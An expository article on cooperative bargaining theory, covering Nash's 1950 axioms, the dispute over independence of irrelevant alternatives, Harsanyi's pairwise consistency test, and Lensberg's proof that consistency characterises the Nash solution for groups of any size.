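# The consistency axiom and the Nash bargaining solution when the number of parties varies

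## The bargaining problem and Nash's solution, 1950

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties who can all gain from cooperating might divide the gains. Suppose that several firms agree how to share the profits of a joint venture, and some then take their shares and leave. The remaining firms could reopen the deal and divide what is left among themselves. A rule for dividing gains is consistent if applying it to what is left always gives these firms the shares they already had, so that they have no reason to reopen the deal. The economist Terje Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, proved that only one rule meets this condition together with three standard ones. The mathematician John Nash (1950) had already derived the same rule in a different way in *The Bargaining Problem*. The rule, now called the Nash solution, picks the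 agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains.

When a single seller faces a single buyer, or an employer faces a union, many bargains would leave both sides better off, and economists since Cournot had struggled to say which one to expect. Nash wanted a definite answer to how much the chance to bargain is worth to each side.

### The model

Nash measured each party's gains with the kind of utility function that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It assigns a number, or utility, to every prospect, and the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u represents a party's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. A utility of 10 for one party and 5 for another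 is therefore no evidence that the first gains twice as much as the second.

A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains a vector of utilities, with one number per party, for each agreement the parties could reach. The disagreement point is the utility vector that results if any party refuses to agree. Because the zero of each party's utility scale is arbitrary, the disagreement point can be set to zero for everyone, so that each party's utility equals its gain from agreement.

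The theory also assumes that the feasible set is compact and convex. Compact means that the set is bounded and includes its own edge, which guarantees that a product of utilities has a maximum in it. The set is convex because parties can agree to randomise. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who cannot settle between the park and the cinema and toss a coin, which gives each of them the average of the two payoffs. Lensberg adds free disposal, which means that if a vector is feasible, so is any non-negative vector that gives nobody more. Finally, the theory assumes that at least one agreement makes every party strictly better off than disagreement.

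An agreement requires the consent of every party. Any party can bring about the disagreement point alone, and no group smaller than the whole can achieve any other outcome. The model therefore excludes coalitions, a limitation that is minor with two parties but becomes significant when there are many.

A solution is a rule that picks one feasible vector for every bargaining problem. Nash defined it for two parties. In Lensberg's version, which follows earlier work by William Thomson, the rule covers every finite group drawn from a pool of potential parties. Nash meant his solution as a prediction of what rational bargainers would settle on, while many later writers have treated it as advice to a fair arbitrator. On either reading, as Kıbrıs points out, two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point must have the same outcome, however different they are physically. Some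 critics think this ignores too much information about the negotiations.

In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, can barter nine small goods but have no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill then gains 12 units and Jack 5, for a product of 60. If Bill also gave up a box, the gains would be 8 and 6, for a product of 48. Comparing Bill's 12 with Jack's 5 has no meaning because the units are arbitrary. If the two can trade in money, and each values it at a constant rate, the solution gives them equal money profits.

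### Four axioms and one rule

Nash used axioms to justify the product over the sum or any other formula. He started from properties that any reasonable solution should have and showed that only the product rule has them all. He stated three outright and built the fourth, scale invariance, into his treatment of utility. Roth (1977) spelled out all four in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*.

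Pareto optimality rules out any outcome if a feasible alternative would make one party better off and nobody worse off.

Symmetry requires that the parties receive equal utilities if the feasible set stays the same when they trade places. Nash interpreted this as equality of bargaining skill. Lensberg uses a slightly stronger axiom, anonymity, under which the outcome depends only on the shape of the problem, not on the parties' names. For example, a rule that splits symmetric problems equally and gives party 1 the most it can get in all others satisfies symmetry but violates anonymity. Anonymity also requires that two different pairs facing problems of identical shape get identical payoffs, a comparison that does not arise when the group is fixed.

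Scale invariance requires that the units used to measure each party's utility do not affect the outcome. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over a tariff t between 0 and 1, where disagreement is worth zero to both. If the Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, the Nash solution is a tariff of one half. Rescaling the Union's utility to 2(1 − t) leaves that tariff unchanged. A rule that maximised the sum of utilities would violate scale invariance, because after the rescaling it would set the tariff at zero even though neither party's preferences had changed. The Nash solution does respond to a change in preferences, and if the candidate becomes risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of t, the tariff falls to one third.

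Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the outcome stay the same when options the parties did not choose are removed from the feasible set and the disagreement point does not change.

Nash's theorem is that the product rule satisfies these four axioms and no other rule does. To prove this, take any two-party problem and find the point where the product of utilities is greatest; convexity ensures that there is only one. Change the units so that this point becomes (1, 1). No feasible point then has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make the whole line between it and (1, 1) feasible, and a small step from (1, 1) along that line would raise the product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the maximum.

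The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose outer edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Nash drew a square; with free disposal, the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) is enough. The solution of the larger set is (1, 1), the only Pareto optimal point that gives both parties equal utility. The original set also contains (1, 1), so by independence that point is its solution too, and by scale invariance one can restore the old units. In the tariff case with the risk-averse candidate, multiplying the Union's utility by 3/2 and the candidate's by √3 moves the Nash point to (1, 1), and every other tariff then gives a sum below 2.

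The argument depends more on independence than on the other axioms, because only independence transfers the easy answer from the symmetric problem to the lopsided one. Dropping symmetry leaves a family of weighted Nash solutions, in which each party's gain enters the product raised to a power that reflects its bargaining strength. Roth showed that Pareto optimality is nearly redundant, since it is enough to require that every party gains something. Suppose such a rule picked a wasteful point z although a better point t was available. Shrink the parties' scales until t lands on z. The shrunken set lies inside the original and contains z, so by independence its solution is z. But by scale invariance its solution is the shrunken image of z, which is a different point, so the rule cannot satisfy both axioms and be wasteful.

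### The dispute over independence

Nash defended independence by arguing that if two rational people would accept a bargain as fair when many others were possible, they should also be willing to agree in advance to rule out some of those others. They would then face the smaller problem and reach the same bargain.

The axiom is open to question because the options a party loses may have been the source of its bargaining strength. Suppose two parties can divide 2 units of utility in any way, so that the solution is (1, 1). If every outcome that gives party 2 more than 1 is then removed, (1, 1) is still feasible, so under the axiom the solution stays the same. Yet party 2 now gets its maximum while party 1 gets only half of its own, so one would expect party 1 to press for more.

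R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa raised this kind of objection in *Games and Decisions* (1957). Thomson summarises it in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (2022) by saying that the axiom covers contractions that are biased towards particular parties and so seem to call for an adjustment in their favour. He prefers the name "contraction independence", because calling the lost alternatives irrelevant prejudges the issue. In an earlier survey he asked, of a contraction skewed against someone, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" The best-known alternative, from Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), gives each party the same fraction of its maximum, which moves the outcome in the example above from (1, 1) to (4/3, 2/3).

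Nash had misgivings about the axiom, but he also supplied what Thomson considers the main reply to its critics. In an introduction reproduced in the blog post *Independence and Implementation* (2011), Thomson explains that real bargainers seldom know exactly which alternatives are available, and that a proposed compromise competes only with others fairly similar to it. This reply works well when the lost options are far from the compromise, but it is less convincing in the example, where the cut reaches the agreement and removes every nearby outcome that party 2 would have preferred.

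The importance of the objection depends partly on what the solution is for. As a description of behaviour, independence has some support. Nydegger and Owen, in *Two-Person Bargaining*, tested the axioms on thirty pairs of subjects under three sets of conditions. The subjects conformed to symmetry and independence but constantly violated scale invariance, perhaps because they compared their gains whenever they could. The sample is small, but the results suggest that independence, the axiom theorists dispute most, describes behaviour better than scale invariance does.

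The case for independence is harder to make for arbitration. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti accepts that independence may be a sensible criterion of rationality for one person's choices, but he finds it hard to see as a requirement of fairness. He still defends the Nash solution, on different grounds. Suppose an arbitrator wants never to pick an outcome if swapping the two parties' payoffs in another feasible outcome would leave both better off. Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that always meets this condition. It does so because it maximizes the product of the payoffs, which swapping does not change. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can violate the condition, as in one of his examples, where it selects roughly (0.78, 0.69) although (0.725, 0.8) is feasible. Swapping the payoffs in the second outcome gives (0.8, 0.725), which is better for both parties than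 the first. Lensberg's theorem also reaches the Nash solution without independence, using consistency instead.

*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) considers rules that may select several outcomes at once. For these rules, the counterpart of independence is a choice axiom due to Kenneth Arrow. Part of Arrow's axiom concerns contraction, and Luce, Raiffa and Thomson's objections affect this part. It requires that an outcome selected from a large set also be selected from any smaller set that contains that outcome. Nakada and Nakamura instead criticise the part about expansion, which requires that when a set grows, the outcomes selected from it either all remain selected or all drop out. They describe a society that cannot rank an equal but poor outcome against an unequal but rich one, and so accepts both. A new outcome then becomes available that is better for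 everyone than the equal one, but its total is smaller than that of the unequal one. It would be natural to drop the old equal outcome and accept both the unequal one and the new one, but Arrow's axiom forbids this.

Their remedy is to weaken the expansion requirement while keeping efficiency, scale invariance and continuity. The rules that satisfy these weaker axioms are the coarse Nash solutions. Under the ordinary Nash solution, one outcome displaces another if it increases the product of utilities by any amount. A coarse version might require that everyone gains or that the product rises by more than some fixed proportion, which leaves near-ties unresolved. The most permissive rule accepts every outcome that no alternative improves on for all parties at once. If a coarse rule treats the parties symmetrically, the outcomes it selects include those of the Nash solution. The Nash solution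 therefore remains acceptable, but it is no longer the only answer.

### From two parties to many

Nash stated his theorem only for two people, but the mathematics extends easily to more. Roth notes that his own result does not depend on there being two parties, and the proof above works for n parties if the line is replaced by the set of points whose utilities add up to n. Lensberg suggests that Nash presumably kept to two because three or more parties may be able to form coalitions, which the model does not represent.

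The Nash solution is harder to interpret when there are more than two parties. With two, the only alternative to a joint agreement is no agreement, but with three, any two might ask whether they could divide their combined share better between themselves while the third keeps what it has. Nash's axioms compare problems that the same parties face, so they do not specify how the outcome for a group should relate to the outcome for some of its members. A case for the Nash solution among many parties needs a principle that connects these outcomes. In 1959 John Harsanyi proposed testing an agreement one pair at a time, holding everyone else's payoff fixed.

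## Harsanyi's pairwise test for agreements among many, 1959

Harsanyi, an economist, came to the problem through the theory of two-party bargaining. His 1956 paper, *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, discussed Nash's theory alongside those of Frederik Zeuthen and John Hicks. His 1959 paper, *A Bargaining Model for the Cooperative n-Person Game*, extended Nash's theory to any number of parties. According to the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*, his Stanford dissertation, written under Kenneth Arrow, had the same title.

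Harsanyi's test applies to every pair of parties in a proposed agreement among many. It considers how the two would divide what is left if everyone else's payoff stayed at the proposed level and they bargained only with each other. The agreement can hold only if every pair would leave its payoffs as they are, a condition that Harsanyi called bilateral equilibrium.

### Why a party would reject the deal

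Lensberg explains Harsanyi's reasoning with three parties who are considering the payoffs (x₁, x₂, x₃). They all know that two-party problems end at the Nash solution, and each knows that the others know it. Party 1 works out what it would get by bargaining with party 2 alone while party 3 keeps x₃. If that is more than x₁, party 1 expects to win a concession from party 2 and rejects the deal. The deal then fails even if party 2 refuses to concede, because it needs everyone's consent.

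Party 1 challenges only one other party because it can then rely on a theory that both of them know. To challenge two parties at once, it would need a theory of three-party bargaining, which is what Harsanyi was trying to construct. This simplification requires assuming that party 3's payoff stays fixed while the other two argue. Lensberg saw no reason why a dissatisfied party should challenge only one other at a time, so he extended the test from pairs to groups of any size.

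Lensberg thinks Harsanyi's condition has a better foundation than independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence treats the group as if it were one person choosing the best option from a list, while Harsanyi's condition rests on what a single party would do in its own interest. This is an advantage if the solution is a prediction, although the prediction is no more reliable than the assumption that pairs settle at the Nash solution.

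### The reduced problem

Let S be the feasible set for a group N, let x be a vector in S, and let P be some of the parties in N. The reduced problem of P at x is the set of payoffs that the members of P can reach while everyone else receives exactly what x gives them:

{ y : y has one number for each party in P, and (y, x₋P) is in S }

Here x₋P is the list of payoffs in x for the parties outside P. With three parties, S is a solid body. If party 3's payoff is held at x₃, the feasible set for parties 1 and 2 is the horizontal slice of S at height x₃.

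The disagreement point stays at zero for both of them, since neither has anything to fall back on if they quarrel.

A slice of a compact, convex set is also compact and convex, and it still satisfies free disposal. However, a slice may contain no point at which both parties gain. For example, if party 3 receives everything, the slice can shrink to the single point (0, 0). Lensberg therefore applies the test only where the slice is a proper bargaining problem. This restriction is the only difference between his version and Harsanyi's.

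Thomson (2011), in *Consistency and its converse*, points out that fixing the other parties' utilities, as the reduced problem does, can leave more options open than fixing their physical shares. Suppose three people are dividing a stock of food and fuel. If the third person's bundle is fixed, the other two can divide only what remains. The reduced problem fixes only the third person's utility, so the other two can also swap some of that person's food for fuel, as long as the third stays equally well off. With a single good, such as money, the two approaches give the same options.

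A solution is bilaterally consistent if it always passes the pairwise test. That is, whenever it selects x for a group, it also selects (xᵢ, xⱼ) for the reduced problem of any two members i and j at x.

### A three-party example

Suppose three parties share six units of a resource. One unit of utility uses up one unit of the resource for party 1, two for party 2 and three for party 3. The feasible payoffs are then the non-negative ones that satisfy

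x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 6.

The parties use x₁, 2x₂ and 3x₃ units of the resource, and the product of these amounts is six times the product of the utilities. Numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so the Nash solution gives each party two units, with payoffs (2, 1, 2/3).

If party 3's payoff is fixed at 2/3, party 3 uses two units of the resource, and parties 1 and 2 face the constraint x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4. The Nash solution of their problem again gives each two units, so their payoffs remain (2, 1). The other two pairs pass the test in the same way.

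The payoffs (3, 1/2, 2/3) also use all six units, so they are Pareto optimal, but they fail the test for every pair:

| Pair | Payoff held fixed | Reduced problem | Its Nash solution | Proposed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | x₃ = 2/3 | x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4 | (2, 1) | (3, 1/2) |
| 1 and 3 | x₂ = 1/2 | x₁ + 3x₃ ≤ 5 | (5/2, 5/6) | (3, 2/3) |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ = 3 | 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 3 | (3/4, 1/2) | (1/2, 2/3) |

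Party 2 can object to either of the others, and party 3 can object to party 1. Serrano and Shimomura, in *Beyond Nash Bargaining Theory*, compare a solution to a court whose decisions the parties can appeal. If the court awarded (3, 1/2, 2/3) and used Nash's rule for pairs, party 2 could accept party 3's share and resubmit the rest of the case. The court would then have to overturn its own ruling by raising party 2's payoff from 1/2 to 1.

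The test can only reject an agreement; it provides no method for reaching a better one. Thomson describes a procedure that takes each pair in turn and replaces the pair's payoffs with the solution of its reduced problem. This procedure converges for only some kinds of problem. It converges in the example because each correction divides a pair's resources equally, and repeated averaging brings everyone to two units. From (3, 1/2, 2/3), a single correction between parties 1 and 2 is enough.

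The Nash solution passes the test in every bargaining problem. Once the other parties' payoffs are fixed, the whole group's product is the pair's product multiplied by a positive constant. If the pair could raise its own product, the group's product would rise too, which is impossible because the Nash solution already maximises it. The same argument works for subgroups of three or more.

### Harsanyi's theorem

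Harsanyi proved a result in the opposite direction. If a continuous, bilaterally consistent solution agrees with the Nash solution whenever there are two parties, then it is also the Nash solution for any larger number of parties.

Lensberg's proof compares two planes. It begins with a feasible set whose outer surface is smooth and has no stretches along which one party could gain without any other party losing. Let x be the outcome the solution selects.

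Every party must gain something at x. If one party received nothing, it could be paired with another so that their reduced problem allowed both to gain. Nash's rule gives both parties a positive payoff in such a problem, so x would fail the test. x must also lie on the outer surface. Otherwise both parties in some pair could do better, and Nash's rule never selects an outcome that both could improve on.

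Because the surface is smooth, exactly one plane touches it at x. Write this plane as

a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ = c.

The coefficients give the rates at which the parties can trade utility near x. If party i gives up a small amount of utility, party j can gain aᵢ/aⱼ times that amount. By bilateral consistency, (xᵢ, xⱼ) is the Nash solution of the pair's reduced problem. At a two-party Nash solution, the edge of the feasible set has the same slope as the curve along which the product is constant, which means that

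aᵢxᵢ = aⱼxⱼ.

Serrano and Shimomura express this condition in percentages: at the Nash solution, a loss of one per cent for one party allows a gain of one per cent for the other. In the example, the coefficients are 1, 2 and 3, and at (2, 1, 2/3) each coefficient times the matching payoff is 2. At (3, 1/2, 2/3), party 1 could raise party 2's payoff by three per cent by giving up one per cent of its own.

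The second plane touches, at x, the surface on which the product of all n payoffs is constant. Its coefficients are proportional to 1/x₁, 1/x₂, …, 1/xₙ. By the equation above, the two planes have the same slope for every pair of parties, so they are the same plane. The feasible set is convex and lies on one side of this plane, while every vector with a larger product than x lies on the other side. So no feasible vector has a larger product, and x is the Nash solution.

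Feasible sets with corners need a further step, because many planes can touch a set at a corner. Such a set can have outcomes that pass every pairwise test without being the Nash solution, and *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity* (Thomson, 2020) gives an example. The proof approximates the set with a sequence of smooth sets. For each smooth set, the argument above shows that the outcome is the Nash solution. By continuity, as the smooth sets approach the original set, their outcomes approach its outcome. The solution must therefore also agree with Nash's at the corner.

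Harsanyi's proof used continuity without stating it, and Lensberg later made the assumption explicit. It is reasonable if small errors in measuring the feasible set should not cause large changes in the outcome. But it is a separate requirement, and Harsanyi's story about a party expecting a concession does not justify it.

The theorem also assumes Nash's rule for pairs. It reduces the problem of many parties to that of two, so anyone who accepts Nash's axioms for two parties needs no further theory of how larger groups should divide their gains. But it gives no new reason to accept those axioms. Someone who rejects independence of irrelevant alternatives can reject Harsanyi's starting point for the same reason. Lensberg's theorem, in the 1980s, removed the assumption about pairs.

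### The same idea in other fields, 1965 to 1985

Other researchers applied similar tests to games in which smaller groups can earn something by themselves. *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory* (Driessen, 1991) traces the first reduced game to *The kernel of a cooperative game* (Davis and Maschler, 1965). In that version, a remaining party can work with any of the parties whose payoffs are fixed, if it pays them their agreed amounts.

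An example from Serrano and Shimomura shows the difference this makes. A party alone earns nothing, parties 1 and 2 together earn 4, parties 1 and 3 earn 3, parties 2 and 3 earn 2, and all three earn 6. Suppose the proposed division is (3, 2, 1). If party 3 receives 1, parties 1 and 2 have 5 to divide. Party 1 could instead work with party 3, pay it 1 and keep 2, while party 2 could do the same and keep 1. These amounts replace the zeros of the pure bargaining problem as the disagreement point. Parties 1 and 2 split the remaining 2 equally, which gives them 3 and 2 again. The other pairs also pass the test, so (3, 2, 1) belongs to the prekernel, a solution that Davis and Maschler introduced. An equal division of (2, 2, 2) fails because parties 1 and 2 would change their shares to 2.5 and 1.5.

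Serrano and Shimomura require each pair of parties to satisfy the Nash slope condition, measured from what each party could get without the other. This condition gives the prekernel when the parties can transfer utility freely, and the Nash solution when the feasible set is convex and smaller groups can achieve nothing.

Michel Balinski and H. Peyton Young (1982) studied how to allocate seats in a parliament in proportion to votes. Lensberg notes that they arrived at a similar axiom, uniformity, independently of Harsanyi. If a method satisfies uniformity, applying it to any group of political parties alone divides that group's seats in the same way as the full allocation does.

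One common method gives each political party the whole number of seats in its exact proportional share, then gives the leftover seats to the parties with the largest fractions. This method violates uniformity. If A, B and C win 568, 162 and 70 votes for eight seats, their exact shares are 5.68, 1.62 and 0.70, and they receive 6, 1 and 1 seats. But applying the method to only A and B, with the seven seats they hold, gives exact shares of about 5.45 and 1.55, so they receive 5 and 2.

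Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler (1985) found consistency in the Talmud's treatment of creditors whose claims add up to more than an estate is worth. *The Talmudic Algorithm* describes consistency as the property that if any group of claimants pools its awards and applies the method again, each member gets the same award as before. For claims of 100, 200 and 300 on an estate of 200, the Talmud awards 50, 75 and 75.

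Under the rule for two claimants, which Thomson calls concede-and-divide, each claimant concedes to the other any part of the total that exceeds its own claim, and they split the rest equally. The claimants of 100 and 200 hold 125 between them. The smaller claimant concedes 25, the larger concedes nothing, and they split the remaining 100 equally, so they end up with 50 and 75, as before. Aumann and Maschler proved that only one rule for larger groups agrees with concede-and-divide for every pair. Like Harsanyi, they started from a rule for two and used consistency to extend it.

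## Lensberg's theorem, 1985 to 1988

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a rule for how two parties divide their gains. Lensberg asked what consistency implies without that assumption. He found that consistency and three standard axioms together imply the Nash solution, for pairs as well as for larger groups.

### Rules for groups of every size

Consistency compares problems that face different groups, so it applies only to solutions that cover many groups. Lensberg took his model of such solutions from Thomson's *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983). He assumes infinitely many potential parties, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

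Thomson asked how a group should divide a fixed supply when new members join. He proposed that if supporting a newcomer requires sacrifices, everyone already present should contribute. For example, if two people hold 3 units each of a stock of 6 and a third person arrives, neither of the first two may end up with more than 3. Thomson proved that the extension of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to any number of parties is the only solution that meets this requirement together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance, anonymity and continuity.

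Lensberg attended Thomson's course at Harvard in the spring of 1981, and the two began a joint project on bargaining with a variable population. Lensberg worked on the case where parties leave. Under his axiom, they take exactly what the agreement gave them, so those who stay sacrifice nothing, whereas Thomson's axiom requires the existing parties to make sacrifices for a newcomer, who has no agreed payoff.

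In the variable-population model, a solution can use different rules for groups of different sizes. For example, it could apply Nash's rule to three parties and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to two. This hybrid satisfies Pareto optimality, anonymity and scale invariance for both group sizes, because none of these axioms relates the outcome for three parties to the outcome for two.

### The building contract

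Lensberg uses an example to show what can go wrong. A bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter can build a house for a fixed sum of money. They ask an arbiter how to share it, and all three accept the proposal and sign a contract. The bricklayer does the brickwork, collects the agreed share and leaves. The carpenter then refuses to start work without a larger part of the remaining money. If the arbiter now supports the carpenter, the painter has good reason to be surprised, since the only change is that the bricklayer has been paid the agreed share.

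The hybrid rule can produce this result. Suppose the sum is 100, the bricklayer and the painter value money in proportion to its amount, and the carpenter is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of the amount. For three parties, the arbiter uses Nash's rule and awards 40 to the bricklayer, 20 to the carpenter and 40 to the painter. After the bricklayer leaves with 40, 60 remains. If the arbiter uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule for two, the painter now receives about 37.1 and the carpenter about 22.9, so the carpenter gains about 2.9 by reopening the deal. Under Nash's rule, the carpenter would again receive 20 and the painter 40.

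Consistency excludes such reversals. Let F be a solution, let T be a bargaining problem for a group Q, and let x = F(T) be the outcome that F picks. For any smaller group P within Q, write T(P, x) for the reduced problem of P at x. The axiom requires that

F(T(P, x)) = x_P,

where x_P is the list of payoffs that x gives to the members of P. As before, the requirement applies only where the reduced problem is a proper bargaining problem. P may have any number of members, including one. Lensberg called the axiom multilateral stability.

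One of Lensberg's applications shows why groups larger than two matter. Suppose a government instructs each municipal electricity company, public university and airline to share costs and benefits fairly among its own clients. If a division is fair for society as a whole but unfair among one organization's clients, that organization would change it, so the division could never last. Because each organization has many clients, a test of pairs alone would not cover its decision.

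### The theorem and its easier half

When there are infinitely many potential parties, a solution satisfies Pareto optimality, anonymity, scale invariance and consistency if and only if it is the Nash solution. Lensberg proved this theorem in his 1985 study and published it as a journal article, *Stability and the Nash solution*, in 1988.

The easier half of the proof shows that the Nash solution satisfies all four axioms. Pareto optimality and scale invariance hold as in Nash's own theorem, and anonymity holds because the product does not depend on the order of the parties. Consistency follows from the argument already given for pairs, which works for a group P of any size because fixing the other parties' payoffs only multiplies P's product by a positive constant. In the building contract, with the bricklayer's payoff fixed at 40, Nash's rule maximises 40 times the product of the other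 two utilities, and the factor of 40 does not affect how the rule divides the remaining 60 between the other two.

The harder half of the proof is showing that no other solution satisfies the four axioms. Lensberg shows that any solution F that satisfies them must agree with Nash's rule, first for most two-party problems, then for the remaining two-party problems, and finally for larger groups.

### A ring of identical bargains

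As in Nash's proof, we can choose the units of utility in a two-party problem S so that the Nash point is (a, a). By scale invariance, it is enough to solve the problem in these units. S then lies on or below the line x₁ + x₂ = 2a and touches it at (a, a).

At this stage Nash enclosed S in a symmetric triangle and used independence to transfer the triangle's solution to S. Lensberg also needed a symmetric problem with an obvious solution, but he had to connect it to S by consistency, so he added parties.

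For example, suppose two parties share 2 units of utility, but party 2 can receive at most 1.1. The Nash point is (1, 1), so a = 1. The problem is lopsided because party 1 could receive as much as 2. Critics of independence use a slightly more extreme example, in which party 2 can receive at most 1.

Suppose n parties sit in a circle, with n copies of S, one for each pair of neighbours. In each copy, one party takes the first role in S, the next party around the circle takes the second, and everyone else receives a. Parties 1 and 2 have these roles in the first copy, and parties n and 1 have them in the last. Let T be the smallest convex set with free disposal that contains all the copies. The parties facing T can choose an outcome from any copy, hold a lottery over outcomes from several copies, or throw utility away.

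If everyone moves one seat around the circle, T stays the same. By anonymity, the outcome must also stay the same, so all n parties receive equal payoffs. In every copy, the two neighbours who face S receive at most 2a between them and the other n − 2 parties receive a each. The total is therefore at most na, and lotteries cannot raise it. The outcome (a, a, …, a) is feasible and reaches this total, so it is the only Pareto optimal outcome with equal payoffs, and F must select it for T.

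The construction is also why Lensberg uses anonymity where Nash used symmetry. Symmetry applies only to problems that stay the same under every exchange of the parties, and T stays the same only under rotation. Adding copies in which the neighbours exchange roles would make T fully symmetric, but one of those copies would let parties 1 and 2 reach the mirror image of S, so their reduced problem would no longer be S.

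### How many parties the ring needs

Suppose parties 3 to n now leave with a each. If the reduced problem for parties 1 and 2 is S, consistency requires F to select (a, a) for S. The reduced problem contains S, because the first copy does. It may also contain other outcomes, since a lottery over the other copies can leave parties 3 to n with a on average while changing what parties 1 and 2 receive.

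Lensberg illustrates this difficulty with the most lopsided case, in which party 2 can receive at most a. With a = 1 and three parties, each copy contains an outcome in which the neighbour in the first role takes everything:

| Who faces S | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Parties 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Parties 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A coin toss between the outcomes in the last two rows gives the parties 1/2, 3/2 and 1 on average. Party 3 still has 1, so (1/2, 3/2) belongs to the reduced problem of parties 1 and 2. But (1/2, 3/2) is not in S, because party 2 can have at most 1 there.

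The effect weakens as the ring grows. A lottery can shift utility from party 1 to party 2 only by passing it through all the other parties. Party 3 must give up utility to party 2 in one copy and get the same expected amount back from party 4 in the next, and so on around the ring until party 1 makes up party n's loss.

To calculate the largest possible shift, let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities of the copies. In copy j, let bⱼ be the amount that the second neighbour gains from the first, compared with an equal split. This amount lies between −a and a, because nobody can lose more than a. Parties 3 to n keep a on average only if pⱼbⱼ is the same number β in each copy from 2 to n. Adding up these n − 1 equal terms gives

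(n − 1)|β| ≤ a(p₂ + … + pₙ) = a(1 − p₁),

so the copies other than the first can shift at most a(1 − p₁)/(n − 1) between parties 1 and 2.

Whether such a shift takes the pair outside S depends on the shape of the frontier near (a, a). Suppose the frontier follows the line x₁ + x₂ = 2a for some distance on both sides, from (a − δ, a + δ) to (a + δ, a − δ). If

n ≥ a/δ + 1,

then a/(n − 1) is no larger than δ. Every payoff pair in the slice is then a weighted average of a point in S, from the first copy, and a point on the flat stretch, from the others, or else gives neither party more than such an average. Since S is convex and satisfies free disposal, all these pairs already belong to S. The reduced problem is therefore exactly S, and by consistency F must select (a, a).

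In the example where party 2 can receive at most 1.1, a = 1 and δ = 0.1, so the ring needs 11 parties. The largest shift is then 1/10, which takes the pair to (0.9, 1.1), an outcome already in S. With 10 parties, the shift could reach 1/9, which would give party 2 slightly more than 1.1. If party 2's limit were 1.01, the ring would need 101 parties. As Thomson notes in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*, the number of added parties goes to infinity as the length of the flat stretch goes to zero.

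### Problems with a corner at the Nash point

When party 2 can receive at most 1, the frontier has a corner at (1, 1), and no ring is large enough. Lensberg deals with such problems by adding one party whose payoff determines how tight the restriction is.

In this example, let three parties share 3 units. Party 3 can receive at most 1, and party 2's payoff must satisfy

x₂ ≤ 1 + 4(1 − x₃).

If party 3 receives 1, the other two face the original problem, in which they share 2 units and party 2 can receive at most 1. Each unit that party 3 gives up raises party 2's limit by 4. Let (z₁, z₂, z₃) be the outcome F selects for the three parties. Party 1 could take any unused utility, so by Pareto optimality the three payoffs add up to 3.

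Suppose z₃ is less than 1, and hold it fixed. An equal split of the rest would give parties 1 and 2 each 1 + (1 − z₃)/2, which is below party 2's limit. The frontier of their reduced problem is therefore flat around the equal split, so the ring argument applies, and parties 1 and 2 must receive equal payoffs, both above 1.

If party 1's payoff is held fixed instead, parties 2 and 3 have less than 2 to share, because party 1 receives more than 1. An equal split would give them less than 1 each, which is below both their limits, so the ring argument applies again and z₂ must equal z₃. But z₂ is above 1 and z₃ is below it, which is a contradiction, so party 3 must receive exactly 1.

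Parties 1 and 2 then share 2 units. If party 2 received less than 1, party 1 would receive more than 1, and the same comparison between parties 2 and 3 would require them to have equal payoffs, which contradicts party 3 having 1. The outcome must therefore be (1, 1, 1). When party 3 leaves with its unit, the original problem remains, so consistency gives (1, 1).

The ring argument may need many parties. If party 3's payoff were 0.99, for example, the flat stretch between parties 1 and 2 would be so short that the ring would need 30 parties. This number grows without limit as party 3's payoff approaches 1, and the proof must exclude every payoff below 1. The proof therefore uses an infinite pool of parties, and Lensberg showed that the theorem fails if the pool is finite.

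The general construction rescales S so that its Nash point is (1, 1) and places it at the height where the added party receives 1. S is then a cross-section of a cone whose tip is slightly higher, at 1 + ε on that party's axis. When the added party receives h, the other two can receive any point in a copy of S magnified by (1 + ε − h)/ε, provided the total for all three does not exceed 3. In the example, ε is 1/4, so the factor is 1 + 4(1 − h). As h falls below 1, the magnified corner moves beyond the limit on the total, and the frontier becomes flat around the equal split.

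F therefore agrees with Nash's rule for every pair of parties. If F were continuous, Harsanyi's theorem would extend this agreement to larger groups, but continuity is not one of Lensberg's four axioms, so he uses the cone again.

Take a problem for m parties, rescale it so that each receives 1 at the Nash point, and add a party k in the same way, limiting the total payoff to m + 1. Party k can always transfer utility to another party one for one. If k had more than party i, a transfer to i would raise the product of their payoffs, so Nash's rule for pairs would not select their current payoffs. Hence k receives no more than anyone else. Pareto optimality then requires the payoffs to sum to m + 1.

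If k receives 1, everyone must receive 1. If k received less, the outcome would lie in the flat part of the frontier, where every pair can trade utility one for one. The pairwise test would then require equal payoffs, which is possible only if everyone receives 1. This contradicts the assumption that k receives less, so everyone receives 1. When k leaves, consistency gives the remaining m parties their Nash payoffs. Only this last step uses consistency for more than two remaining parties.

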